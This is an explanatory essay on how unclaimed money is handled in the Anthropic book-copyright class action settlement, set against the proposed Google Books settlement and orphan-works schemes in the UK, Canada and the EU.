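# Where leftover money should go in settlements over AI training data

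## How a settlement fund works and why money is left over

Leftover money is the part of a class action settlement that never reaches the people it was meant for. American courts call it residual or unclaimed funds. Most settlements that pay a large group out of a fixed sum have some left over, because people move, die or throw away the settlement notice. A judge then has to decide who gets their share. The question arose for artificial intelligence in 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

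Missing owners cannot argue about what happens to their money. The company that paid, the lawyers, the owners who filed claims, and the charities hoping for a grant all have a use for it and can argue their case. Much of the law on leftover settlement money is meant to stop one or another of these parties from profiting because the owners are missing.

### What a class action does to people who stay silent

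A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone with the same kind of claim. In US federal courts, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these suits. A judge certifies the class after finding that the claims are alike enough to try together and that the named plaintiffs will represent the rest adequately. The judge also appoints class counsel, the lawyers for the whole class.

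If the two sides settle, they ask the judge for preliminary approval. A settlement administrator, a firm that specialises in this work, then sends notice to everyone it can find. Recipients can file a claim form, object to the terms, do nothing, or opt out, which means leaving the class and keeping the right to sue alone. Everyone who does not opt out is a class member and gives up the legal claims that the settlement resolves, even if they never file a claim form. This surrender of legal claims is called the release.

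So an owner who does nothing gives up the claim, which benefits the defendant, and gets no money in return. This is why leftover money raises a question of fairness.

Rule 23(e) is the main protection for class members. Before a settlement becomes final, the judge must check that the notice was reasonable, hold a hearing, and find it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge must weigh, among other things, how well the plan for distributing the money will work.

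### The Anthropic book settlement

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. They alleged that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries to build its AI (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). The libraries were Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that stocking a permanent library with pirated copies was not. The two sides settled that August, while Anthropic was still asking an appeals court to reverse the class certification. Euronews' *Harry Potter publisher gets initial €8.6m payout from Anthropic* (2026) calls the case the largest copyright class action in US history.

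Far fewer than seven million books qualified for payment. The class covers only books that have a standard book number or an Amazon identifier and were registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. Registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. That left 482,460 books, which the parties put on a Works List. Several Italian publishers and others asked for a wider list. The judge refused because owners of unlisted books keep their claims and can still sue (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

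An orphan work is a copyrighted work whose owner nobody can identify or locate. The registration rule affects leftover money because it excludes the worst cases, which are books that no one ever registered. Every book on the Works List has had at least one claimant named in a public record, though the name may be decades old.

Under paragraph 1.29 of the parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the release covers Anthropic's downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. Faisal writes that the settlement pays for the piracy and not for the training. That is a fair account of where the bargaining power came from, but the release also covers past training, so an owner who stayed in the class can no longer sue over past training on a listed book. The release does not cover claims about what the models produce or about anything Anthropic did after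 that date, and it grants no licence for the future. Paragraph 1.31 extends the release to the heirs, executors and estates of class members.

In return Anthropic pays into an escrow account in four instalments:

| Instalment | Latest due date |
|---|---|
| $300 million | Five business days after preliminary approval |
| $300 million | Five business days after final approval |
| $450 million | Twelve months after preliminary approval |
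| $450 million | Twenty-four months after preliminary approval |

A large enough fundraising round or stock market listing brings the two later payments forward. Both earn interest until Anthropic pays. If Anthropic's own additions had taken the Works List past 500,000 books, the company would have owed another $3,000 for each extra book. The number of claims does not affect what Anthropic owes, so low turnout changes only who shares the money.

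The net fund is what remains after lawyers' fees, costs and reserves. The administrator, JND Legal Administration, divides it equally among the books, and co-owners then split each book's share.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Her order describes an unusually thorough search for class members. JND drew addresses from the Copyright Office, more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations and web searches, and sent notices to 594,945 potential class members. The notices that were not returned as undeliverable covered 99.5 percent of the listed books, but they went to only 506,194 people and companies, about 85 percent of the addressees. Some of the missing 15 percent may be duplicate records. A book counts as covered if its publisher got the notice, even if its author did not.

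The judge was strict about owners who tried to opt out late. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, asked to opt out on 30 June 2026, more than four months after the 9 February deadline. The judge held Passman to the release because JND had posted three notices to Passman's known address and none had come back. She excused two co-authors, Esquivel and Castells. Esquivel, who is Castells's aunt, lives in Mexico, could not read the English notice and had suffered a stroke. The search for owners had missed Castells, who never received a notice and was able to opt out only because Esquivel passed on the news.

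### Where the payments stand

Class counsel and Anthropic told the court on 23 October that they expected to make the first payments in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). Faisal reported on 28 November that money was reaching writers, including the novelist Courtney Milan. The payment for each book in this round was $2,203.56, about 70 percent of the full award, which is the share the Authors Guild had told American writers to expect in its *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). That percentage matches Anthropic's first three instalments, which make up $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion settlement.

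Anthropic's stock market listing means the last $450 million it owes authors is due early. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), far above the $10 billion that triggers early payment. Trading began on 19 November, and Faisal puts the payment deadline at around 19 December. As of 28 November, Anthropic had not yet paid the money.

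Receipts at Bloomsbury, the British publisher of Harry Potter, give an idea of how much of the first round has not yet been paid. Bloomsbury told investors in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved* that it had 14,087 titles on the list and expected to split each payment equally with the author. At half of $2,203.56 per title, it would receive about $15.5 million. It had received $9.3 million by 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). The comparison is rough because academic titles can follow other splits, but it suggests that a large minority of the company's books are disputed, unclaimed or missing paperwork.

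The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), called the deal the first major AI copyright settlement. More may follow, since in late November 2026 another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries. Private deals between companies don't create a comparable fund. When a publisher or record label settles its own suit with an AI developer, or sells it a licence, the money goes to a party that signed the contract, and no one outside the deal gives up a legal claim. The label may owe its artists a share, depending on their own contracts.

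### Three ways for money to be left over

The simplest source of leftover money is a book that nobody claims. By 16 April 2026, owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the listed books, or 91.3 percent, leaving about 42,000 unclaimed. A settlement could set aside a share for each unclaimed book and decide later how to use it, but the Anthropic settlement seems not to have done so. Paying $2,203.56 on all 482,460 books would have taken $1.06 billion, more than Anthropic's first three instalments before interest, and fees and costs had to come out of the same money. Faisal gives the number of claimed books as nearly 450,000, which would put the payments at about $990 million, within the three instalments. Faisal also describes all of these books as having an undisputed split, which is hard to reconcile with the sums because it would leave almost nothing in reserve for the disputed ones. If the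 arithmetic is right, the owners who filed claims have already begun to receive the unclaimed books' shares as part of their first payment.

The claims rate by work does not show when a co-owner is missing, because a book counts as claimed once any owner files. Most traditionally published books have at least two owners in the class: the publisher, which holds the legal right to make copies, and the author, who signed that right away for royalties and so remains a "beneficial" owner. The default split is half each for books outside education, while the contract decides the split for educational books. If the publisher files and the author's estate does not, then under the default split half of that book's share belongs to someone who has not filed a claim.

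A claimant may also ask for the full payment for a book when someone else is entitled to a share. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) describes how notices that JND sent to claimants in early September 2026 revealed that several publishers had claimed 100 percent of the payment for books whose authors were owed part of it. Publishers then began amending the claims, the Authors Guild reported, and the administrator extended the time for submitting evidence from 30 days to 60. Living authors caught these errors because they had filed their own claims and received a message showing the proposed split. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, those messages went to claimants, so an heir who never filed would not have received one, and nobody else had much reason to complain.

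Finally, some owners never collect the payments that the administrator issues. They may have moved, closed the account, or died after filing the claim. A cheque from the fund becomes void after 90 days. If an electronic transfer fails, JND has 30 days to try to reach the payee. If the transfer still has not gone through 90 days after the first attempt, the money returns to the pool.

Disputed money does not count as leftover, because it has an owner who has yet to be determined. When co-owners disagree about a split, JND keeps the book's payment in escrow while they negotiate. If they cannot agree, a special master, Theodore Cheng, decides.

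### Why copyright loses track of its owners

In any class action, some people never cash their cheques. Copyright adds other difficulties, mainly because it lasts so long. A US copyright in a modern book lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, so for most of its term it belongs to one or more heirs, or to the heirs of those heirs. Some of them do not know that they own anything. Many books earn nothing for decades, and an estate that receives no royalty statements has little reason to tell a publisher about a change of address.

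Publishers also merge, sell their lists or go out of business, and their contracts pass to a successor that may never have reviewed them. The law does not require anyone to record these transfers with the Copyright Office, so a registration shows who owned the copyright when the book was registered and may not name any current owner.

Reversion of rights, which is unrelated to the reversion of settlement money discussed below, can also make it unclear who owns a book. Many publishing contracts let an author take the rights back once a book goes out of print. An author may have done so by letter thirty years ago while the publisher's database still lists the title, or may have been entitled to ask and never did. Out-of-print books are contentious in the Anthropic settlement for this reason. According to Faisal, the Authors Guild has warned that many publishers are still contesting authors'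 shares of them. Co-authors, illustrators and translators can also own rights, and any of them may be the missing owner.

### Where leftover money can go

The administrator can hold leftover money for a time in case the owner appears. Redistribution shares it among class members who claimed, usually in proportion to their first payments. Escheat transfers it to a government, which in many schemes keeps it available to the owner. Reversion returns it to the defendant. Cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", gives it to a third party, usually a charity, whose work serves the class members' interests. Each option can be used honestly or can amount to capture, which means steering the money to benefit the defendant, the lawyers or an organisation close to them.

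Paragraphs 1.34 and 2.1(g) of the Anthropic settlement's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* rank the options for leftover money, with redistribution first. Uncollected money stays in the fund, and the administrator shares it among the class members who received their earlier payments, in proportion to those payments. The administrator can do this more than once. If postage would use up the money in a final round, the administrator may pay only the people who can take electronic transfers.

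Cy pres is available only when another round of payments is not feasible. Under paragraph 1.34, a round is not feasible if it would cost more to send than it would deliver. Class counsel would then propose a recipient, and both Anthropic and the judge would have to approve it, though Anthropic may not unreasonably withhold consent. The stated aim is "to eliminate any cy pres award" as far as possible. Anthropic gets no money back unless the whole settlement ends under its termination clauses.

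Neither paragraph reserves money for an owner who turns up after the claims deadline of 30 March 2026 or sends any to a state's unclaimed property office. If an heir discovered in 2028 that a grandparent's novel was on the Works List, the release would already bind the estate, and the novel's share would have gone to the owners of other books unless the judge excused the delay.

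## Estimating how much will go unclaimed

How much money moves from missing owners to the owners who filed depends on three numbers: the net fund (F), the number of eligible works (N) and the number of claimed works (C). If someone had claimed every work, each would have received F/N, the equal share. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement divides the fund among the claimed works only, so each of them receives F/C. The gain on one claimed work is therefore F/C − F/N. Multiplying that by the C works that gain gives the total transfer:

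F(1 − C/N)

In other words, N − C works go unclaimed, and each leaves one equal share behind for the rest.

### The arithmetic of the Anthropic payments

The figures for the first round come from the *Status Report* (2026) that Class Counsel filed on 2 September. The lawyers expected the escrow account to hold about $1,083,000,000 by mid-November and put F at $991,007,024.84 after fees, expenses and a reserve for future costs. The final count of claimed books, C, was 449,731. Dividing F by C gives the $2,203.56 per book that owners began to receive in November.

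The Works List has 482,460 books, and an equal share for each was $2,054.07. Because some owners did not claim their shares, the first round redistributed $67.2 million, or about $149 for each claimed book.

Dividing by C also means the administrator reserved nothing for the 32,729 unclaimed books. The 449,731 claimed books include the disputed ones, so Faisal was wrong to call them all undisputed.

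N needs a small correction because the owners of 1,802 listed books opted out, so their shares did not go unclaimed. Removing those books lowers N to 480,658, raises the equal share to $2,061.77 and cuts the transfer to $63.8 million. This may remove too many books, since a book still belongs in N if its author opted out but its publisher stayed in and claimed. The true transfer in the first round lies between the uncorrected figure and $63.8 million.

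Anthropic's last instalment adds $450 million plus interest. The lawyers take the remaining 30 percent of their fee from it, about $30.5 million, which leaves roughly $933 for each claimed book before interest. An unofficial estimate in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) is about the same. Over both rounds, a claimed book should receive about $3,136, compared with an equal share of about $2,935. In total, about $91 million will shift from unclaimed books to claimed ones.

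Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reproduces an earlier calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of $3,127.28 per book. The two totals are close partly by luck, because Milan used the April count of claimed books, which was too low, and left out the interest, and these two effects nearly cancel.

The same arithmetic gives the cost of accepting late claims. Class Counsel reported that a small number of class members had missed the deadline and asked to file anyway. Counsel said the judge would have to decide. Each extra book lowers the first payment on every other book by about half a cent. A thousand extra books would cost the owners of each claimed book about $7 out of $3,136.

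### Missing co-owners and uncollected payments

The formula counts books, so it leaves out missing owners of books that a co-owner has claimed. If p is the share of claimed books with a missing co-owner and s is the fraction of the payment due to that owner, the money at stake is psF. If author and publisher split the payment evenly, each percentage point of p represents about $5 million in the first round and $7 million over the whole settlement.

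The distribution plan keeps p down. According to Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), any owner identified in a claim receives a cheque even without filing. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) also assured writers that an author who never filed would still get a share if the publisher had. But Writer Beware quotes an answer from the settlement website under which a co-owner forfeits their payment for a book if the administrator cannot reach them, or if they do not respond after "reasonable notice efforts". An author who has moved house, or an heir who takes the letter for a scam, can lose half a book's payment while the book still counts as claimed.

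The share of owners who filed claims was probably well below the share of books claimed. Class Counsel told the court that, as of 19 March, the administrator had 99,450 claims covering 264,809 books, or 55 percent of the list. That is about one claim for every five of the 506,194 people and companies whose notices were not returned. The comparison is rough, because some recipients were duplicates, some owned none of the books, and many claims were still to come. The two rates can differ widely because one company can claim thousands of books.

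Uncollected payments can't be estimated yet. The administrator won't know how much money has come back until cheques from the first round become void in late February 2027.

### Why owners claimed so many of the books

The share of works claimed rose from 55 percent in mid-March to 91.3 percent four weeks later, and reached 93.2 percent by September. An estimate of the leftover money based on the mid-March rate would have been far too high, and some authors did expect a windfall. The Authors Guild calculated that owners would have received about $4,876 per book if claims had stopped at the March count, and about $2,931 at the April count. Both figures cover the whole settlement and assume higher legal fees than the judge later allowed.

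The table applies the formula to the first round, holding F at $991.0 million and N at 482,460. The 10 percent row is hypothetical.

| Claims rate by work | Claimed books | Payment per claimed book | Moved from unclaimed books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 48,246 | $20,541 | $891.9 million |
| 54.9 percent (19 March 2026) | 264,809 | $3,742 | $447.1 million |
| 91.3 percent (16 April 2026) | 440,490 | $2,250 | $86.2 million |
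| 93.2 percent (final count) | 449,731 | $2,204 | $67.2 million |

The Guild partly credits the late surge to its own campaign reminding authors about the deadline, but large publishers probably account for more of it. Claims for about 176,000 books came in between the two counts, and in March Class Counsel had told the court that some of the largest class members had yet to file. Bloomsbury's 14,087 titles alone are almost 3 percent of the list. A publisher of that size has good reason to spend weeks checking its contracts and then file at the last moment, so when a few companies own much of the property, the claims rate partway through the period is a poor guide to the final rate.

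JND sent owners notices by post and email, then reminder postcards and emails. It advertised on Google's display network, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where its ads appeared more than 100 million times, and then ran another 44.6 million reminders. It also placed notices in trade papers such as *Publishers Weekly* and *Writer's Digest* and in general newspapers in the US and Canada, and sent a press release to about 5,000 media outlets. Publishers' associations, authors' societies and two big talent agencies told their members and clients. By 19 March the settlement website had had more than a million visitors.

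Most class actions can't match this campaign's direct notice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared the campaign's reach with the 70 to 95 percent that the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, considers reasonable. The campaign's reach was 99.5 percent by book, which is above that range, and 85 percent by addressee, which is near the middle of it.

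Some of the best publicity cost the fund nothing. The national press covered the case, and rival law firms ran campaigns urging owners to opt out and sue separately. Class counsel complained to the judge that some of the campaign material was misleading, but owners who saw it still learned that their books were on a list and that the claim was worth money.

The list was hard to make. Anthropic had no record of whose books it had taken, and it had opposed class certification partly for that reason. The plaintiffs and their experts spent thousands of hours matching the pirate libraries' catalogues against book numbers and copyright registrations. The settlement price covered up to 500,000 books, so Anthropic could have added about 17,500 more at no cost and obtained a release for each. It added none, and Class Counsel argued that this was strong evidence that the list was complete. The argument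 has some force, because Anthropic had a reason to add every eligible book it knew of, but there could still have been eligible books that neither side had found.

Once the list existed, claiming was easy. An owner could type a title into the settlement website and learn whether it qualified, without having to remember a purchase or find a receipt. The payment was about $3,000 a book, or half that for an author who split the payment, which was enough to make filling out a form worthwhile. At that rate, a publisher with thousands of listed titles could afford to have staff go through its old contracts.

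### Claims rates in other class actions

The Authors Guild puts the typical claims rate in a class action at around 10 percent, and Writer Beware cites lower estimates. Neither gives a source, but the best-known measurement is consistent with both. The US Federal Trade Commission collected data from settlement administrators for its 2019 study *Consumers and Class Actions*. In the median case that required a claim, 9 percent of the people who received a notice filed one. When the agency weighted cases by the number of notices, so that larger cases counted more, the average was 4 percent.

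Claim rates are higher when the payment is large and the administrator has good addresses. About 22 percent of the class filed claims in Facebook's $650 million settlement over face recognition in Illinois, which a judge approved in 2021. Those claimants expected at least $345 each. In *Sierra v. City of New York*, over police treatment of protesters in the Bronx, 86 percent claimed in 2023. That class was small, the city's records helped identify it, and each person stood to receive $21,500. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Sierra* when it rejected an objector's complaint that too few owners were taking part in the Anthropic settlement.

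These are rates by person, so nobody should set them directly beside 93.2 percent of works. A simple model puts them on the same footing. Suppose that large owners hold a fraction b of the works and claim all of them, while small owners claim a fraction s of theirs. The claims rate by work is then:

b + (1 − b)s

If small owners of books had claimed at the median rate for consumer classes (s = 9 percent), large owners would have needed to hold about 92 percent of the Works List to produce the final claim rate. That seems too high, given how many self-published and reverted titles are on the list and how many separate claims had arrived by March. So individual authors must have claimed at several times the consumer rate.

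The closest earlier case is the freelance writers' settlement, *In re Literary Works in Electronic Databases Copyright Litigation*. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that newspapers and magazines had needed permission from freelance authors before putting their articles in databases such as LexisNexis. Publishers and database companies agreed in 2005 to pay between $10 million and $18 million to settle the resulting class action. The databases held millions of articles, and the parties had no list that separated the freelance pieces from staff work or connected them to a living author. Without the total number of freelance articles, it is impossible to calculate the share of them that were claimed.

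The settlement sorted articles by copyright registration. Writers who had registered in time could receive up to $1,500 for an article, because they could have sought statutory damages, the fixed sums that a court can award without proof of loss. Owners of unregistered articles, who held more than 99 percent of the claims, could receive as little as $5, and their payments would shrink first if the claims exceeded the cap. An appeals court rejected the deal in 2011 because writers with only unregistered work had no separate representation. The parties revised it, a judge approved the new version in 2014, and some 2,500 writers received about $9 million in 2018. That was thirteen years after the first agreement, long enough for many people who had filed to move or die.

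### Images, web text, music and code

A settlement over most other kinds of training data would look more like the freelance writers' case than the book case, partly because fewer of the works would be registered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that, because of the limits on the class, every listed book had a registration that could be used as evidence and qualified for statutory damages. Registration therefore gave the administrator a name to start from and made a payment of $3,000 plausible. Photographers, bloggers and programmers rarely register their work in time, so a class that included them would have poor records and weak claims to damages.

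The problem gets worse as the number of works grows. LAION-5B, a public dataset that image generators have used for training, lists 5.85 billion pictures with captions. If a settlement spread the whole $1.41 billion net fund from the Anthropic case over that many images, each would earn 24 cents. A photographer with 200 pictures in the set would be due $48 and would have to identify them all. Stock photo agencies could file claims for millions of images by computer. Suppose the agencies held 20 percent of the images and everyone else claimed at the consumer median of 9 percent. By the model above, the claims rate would be 27 percent, and about $1 billion of the fund would belong to people who had not come forward. The 20 percent is a guess, but more than half the fund would go unclaimed unless large owners held about 45 percent of the images or small owners claimed at a much higher rate than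 consumers usually do.

Web text has no equivalent of an ISBN. A page may have changed many times since a crawler copied it, and the site's owner often doesn't own what other people have posted there, much of it under pseudonyms. An administrator could contact the operators of large sites, but those operators could then claim the full payment, as a publisher can by filing for 100 percent, and the writers would be far less likely to notice.

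Music is better documented, with separate code numbers for recordings and compositions, and the major labels and music publishers would file claims in bulk. But a single track usually has two copyrights, several songwriters may share the composition, and the records for recordings and compositions often don't match. In 2021 streaming services gave the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays US songwriters and music publishers, about $424 million in past royalties that the services had not matched to owners. The services were already streaming those songs under licence, so a settlement trying to find the same people from a list of training files would probably do no better.

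Direct notice would be cheap for software, because public code usually carries a history that records who changed each line, often with an email address. But many of those addresses no longer work, and the programmer's employer may own the code. A popular project can also have thousands of contributors, which would leave most of them with a payment too small to be worth filing a claim for.

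## Holding money for owners who have not been found

The administrator of the Anthropic settlement set aside no money for the owners of the 32,729 unclaimed books. A settlement can instead put the missing owners' shares in an account and pay someone to look for them. The owners who claimed then receive less at first, and how much they get back later depends on how many missing owners turn up. If the people searching also receive the money when a search fails, they have a reason not to search very hard.

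The most detailed plan of this kind was part of a proposed settlement over Google Books. The parties revised it to try to fix the incentives in the first version, but neither version took effect.

### The 2008 Google Books agreement

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of several large research libraries so that people could search the books and read short extracts. Authors brought a class action in 2005, and publishers sued separately. In October 2008 the two sides announced a $125 million settlement, part of which would pay owners at least $60 for each book Google had already scanned.

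The settlement also let Google sell libraries subscriptions to the whole collection, sell readers online access to single books, and run advertising beside the pages. In the class notice, *Google Books Search Settlement* (2009), the parties promised copyright owners 63 percent of the revenue. Google would put $34.5 million into a new non-profit, the Book Rights Registry, which would collect the owners' money and pay it to those who had registered.

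Under the Google arrangement, Google would have needed the owner's permission to sell a book still in print. It could have sold an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop, and most of the books were out of print. The arrangement would therefore have produced new money for missing owners every year, while the Anthropic fund is a fixed sum for past conduct.

The Registry would have kept that money for only five years. If the owner had not come forward by then, the money would have paid the Registry's expenses, and anything left would have gone to the registered owners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2009) described the conflict this created within the class. Authors and publishers would make up the Registry's board and share whatever the missing owners failed to collect. If the missing owners were never found, the known owners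 would gain more as Google earned more from the missing owners' books. The department noted that the largest publishers would still benefit from the out-of-print books even though, according to the parties, they would probably negotiate their own deals with Google.

The parties replied that sales would restore value to old books and that owners would come forward to collect it. The department called this plausible but said a court could not excuse a conflict of interest on an untested hypothesis. The Anthropic settlement has since partly tested it, as owners claimed 93 percent of the books when about $3,000 was available for each. Most out-of-print titles in a subscription database would probably have earned far less, so the parties' theory remains doubtful for the books that mattered most.

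The attorneys general of Missouri, Connecticut, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Washington opposed the Google Books settlement's plan for money owed to owners who could not be found, according to CRN's *State AGs On Google Books Settlement*. State unclaimed property laws generally require a holder to hand such money to the state.

Marybeth Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, told Congress in *Competition and Commerce in Digital Books* (2009) that many out-of-print books have owners whom a search would find. The American books in the settlement all had copyright registrations, so a search would at least have a record to start from. Peters warned that people would treat every book missing from the Registry's database as an orphan work. An owner might stay out of the database after receiving no notice, finding the terms confusing, or deciding not to license the book at all.

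How useful a holding period is depends partly on why the owner hasn't claimed the money. If an owner is hard to find, more time and a better search may help. An owner who has read the notice and ignored it may need only a reminder, or may never want the money.

### The 2009 amendment

The Justice Department had suggested fixing the settlement by giving owners longer to claim, spending all the unclaimed money on searching for owners, or appointing guardians for the missing ones. In November 2009 the parties signed a new version that used parts of each idea. The Authors Guild told its members that unclaimed money would now go only to charities and to finding owners.

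Under section 6.3 of the *Amended Settlement Agreement* (2009), the Registry would hold the revenue from an unclaimed book for its owner. Once money had gone unclaimed for at least five years, the Registry could spend up to 25 percent of it on looking for owners, including through collecting societies and authors' associations. It would divide that cost among all unclaimed books in proportion to their earnings. After holding money for ten years, the Registry could ask the court to let it go to literacy charities.

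Suppose a novel earned $100 in the first year and its author had died. From the sixth year, the Registry could spend up to $25 of that on its search. If the author's daughter came forward in the eighth year, she would collect $75, leaving interest aside, even if the search had not helped find her. If no one came forward, the $75 could go to charity in the eleventh year. Each later year's earnings would have their own ten-year period.

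Before giving the money to charity, the Registry had to consult Google and the libraries, then notify every state attorney general and every owner it had found, all of whom could address the court. The recipients had to be registered charities that promote literacy, education or free expression in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia, with each country's share depending on its number of books. The agreement barred the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and other trade organisations, so the money could not go to the plaintiffs' own associations.

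The amendment also created a guardian, the Unclaimed Works Fiduciary, who could not be a book author, a publisher or a publisher's employee. The Registry's board would choose the fiduciary by a supermajority, with the court's approval. The Registry would need the fiduciary's consent to any spending on searches for owners and to the timing of any request to pay a charity.

In its second brief, *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2010), the U.S. Department of Justice accepted that the amendment had removed the direct financial conflict, since known owners could no longer receive missing owners' revenue. It doubted that a fiduciary serving under the Registry's board would be independent, and the parties had not published the Registry's charter. It also pointed out that a registered owner could renegotiate the 63 percent share, set a book's price or stop Google from displaying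 the book, but the fiduciary could do none of these things for a missing owner.

Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, made the harshest criticism. His *Objection of the State of Connecticut to Amended Class-Action Settlement* described the fiduciary as little more than an employee and objected to the spending on searches. State law forbade holders of unclaimed property to deduct costs from it without the State Treasurer's permission. Blumenthal also argued that the Registry had little reason to look for owners in the first five years, because each one it found would reduce the money it could spend later.

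That last argument has some force but is weaker than the objection to the 2008 plan. The Registry could spend the 25 percent only on searching, so the authors and publishers on its board would not have profited from a failed search. But neither the Registry's staff nor Google would have gained from a successful one. The staff would have kept their budget, Google would have kept selling the book, and the money would have left the account after ten years whatever they did. Section 6.3 also gave the right to audit the unclaimed money to Google, which had no reason to complain about a poor search, rather than to the fiduciary.

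The Justice Department proposed a simpler process. Google would wait, perhaps for two years after the Registry had publicly listed a title. Google or the Registry would then have to make a reasonably diligent search for the owner and publish the result before Google could sell the book. Google would have lost sales during the delay, which would have given it a reason to want the search finished.

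### Why Judge Chin rejected the deal

Judge Denny Chin (2011) refused to approve the amended agreement in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, although he thought most of the usual tests favoured it. Experienced lawyers had negotiated it at arm's length, and the money was reasonable given the risk of losing at trial. He rejected the complaint about poor notice because the parties had sent more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages.

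His main reason would have applied even if every owner had been easy to find. The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, but the agreement would have let Google sell entire books for years to come. Google's lawyer admitted that Google would not have tried to defend such sales in court. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, lets a class settlement release claims that were not in the lawsuit only if they arise from the same facts. *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011), a post on law scholar James Grimmelmann's blog, The Laboratorium, concluded that the release of future claims was enough by itself to defeat the deal.

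Several of Chin's other reasons did concern missing owners. He found that the named plaintiffs did not adequately represent them, since the parties had little incentive to look for people who might then withdraw their books. When the plaintiffs argued that every class action has members who never respond, Chin answered that such people normally give up a claim for past harm, whereas here an owner's silence would have given Google a licence to use the book in the future. He thought Congress should decide who looks after orphan books and on what terms, although Congress had considered bills on orphan works in 2006 and 2008 and passed neither. He also worried that Google alone would have the right to sell unclaimed books, which no competitor could safely copy.

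An author from Texas wrote to the court about a book that could be mistaken for an orphan. Her grandfather had published his own memoir in 1988 and died in the 1990s. Google would probably not have found a publisher for it, but the family knew that his three daughters owned the copyright.

The remaining objections came from owners who were easy to find. Academic authors often wanted free access more than revenue, and foreign authors and governments argued that the settlement violated international law. Chin took the academics' complaint as further evidence of poor representation. He did not decide whether the settlement violated international law, but he thought the foreign objections were another reason to leave the matter to Congress. He thought the privacy concerns were real but not a reason to reject the settlement.

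Chin did not rule on the holding period. Five states had objected to the rules for unclaimed money, but he set their objections aside because there was no unclaimed money yet. His decision is therefore weak authority against keeping money for missing owners. It also supports the Anthropic settlement on one point, because Anthropic's release covers past conduct and gives the company no licence for later use.

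Judge Chin urged the parties to try an opt-in settlement, in which Google could sell only the books of owners who had agreed. That would have removed almost all unclaimed revenue, but the parties never submitted such a settlement. The publishers settled privately in 2012. Chin held in 2013 that the scanning and snippets were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015.

### Holding rules outside the courts

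Several countries have laws that do what Chin thought Congress should do. Under the United Kingdom's scheme, which opened in 2014, anyone who wants to use an orphan work must first search diligently for the owner and then apply to the Intellectual Property Office, a government agency, for a licence. The licence lasts up to seven years, applies only in the UK and is not exclusive, so a competitor can apply for the same work. The applicant pays the fee in advance, and the office holds it for eight years from the date of the licence. After that, the office may use the money to cover the scheme's running costs and must spend any surplus on social, cultural or educational activities.

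The UK office can therefore benefit from an owner's absence, but it does not own competing copyrights or carry out the search. The scheme's main limitation is scale. A publisher can search for the owner of a photograph it wants on a book cover, but an AI developer that had copied a few hundred thousand books could not search for every owner at an acceptable cost unless it already had a list like the one in the Anthropic case.

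Canada's Copyright Board can also license a work whose owner nobody can locate, and the owner can claim the fee until five years after the licence expires. The board has often let the fee go to a collecting society, an organisation that licenses works for many owners and divides the income among them. The society can use the money straight away but must promise to pay the owner if they appear in time. This avoids leaving small sums in an account, but it works only if the society survives and has enough money to pay later claims.

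In the European Union, collecting societies hold unclaimed money under Article 13 of the 2014 directive on collective rights management. A society must normally pay owners within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money. It keeps money owed to owners it cannot identify or find separate in its accounts. Within three more months it must give its members and other societies a list of the works involved, and if this does not lead to the owners, it must publish the list within another year. Three years after the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, the society can treat the money as non-distributable if it has taken the required steps to find the owners.

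The society's members then vote on how to use the money, although national law can limit them to social, cultural and educational purposes. The European scheme therefore shares the weakness of the 2008 Google agreement, because the members may vote to benefit themselves. Music societies and similar bodies often share unclaimed royalties by market share. Unlike the Google agreement, the directive requires the society to publish the list of works before it can use the money, and lets the owner claim until the national limitation period ends.

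| Scheme | How long the money waits | Where it goes if no owner appears |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2008 version | Five years | The Registry's expenses, then registered owners |
| Google Books, 2009 version | Ten years, with up to a quarter available for searching after five | Literacy charities, if the court agrees |
| UK orphan works licence | Eight years from the licence | Costs of the scheme, then social, cultural and educational uses |
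| Canadian licence for unlocatable owners | Until five years after the licence ends | Often a collecting society, which may use it sooner |
| EU collecting societies | Three years from the end of the financial year of collection | Whatever the members choose, within national limits |
| Anthropic, unclaimed books | No holding period | Owners of claimed books |
| Anthropic, uncollected payments | 90 days | Owners who received their payments |

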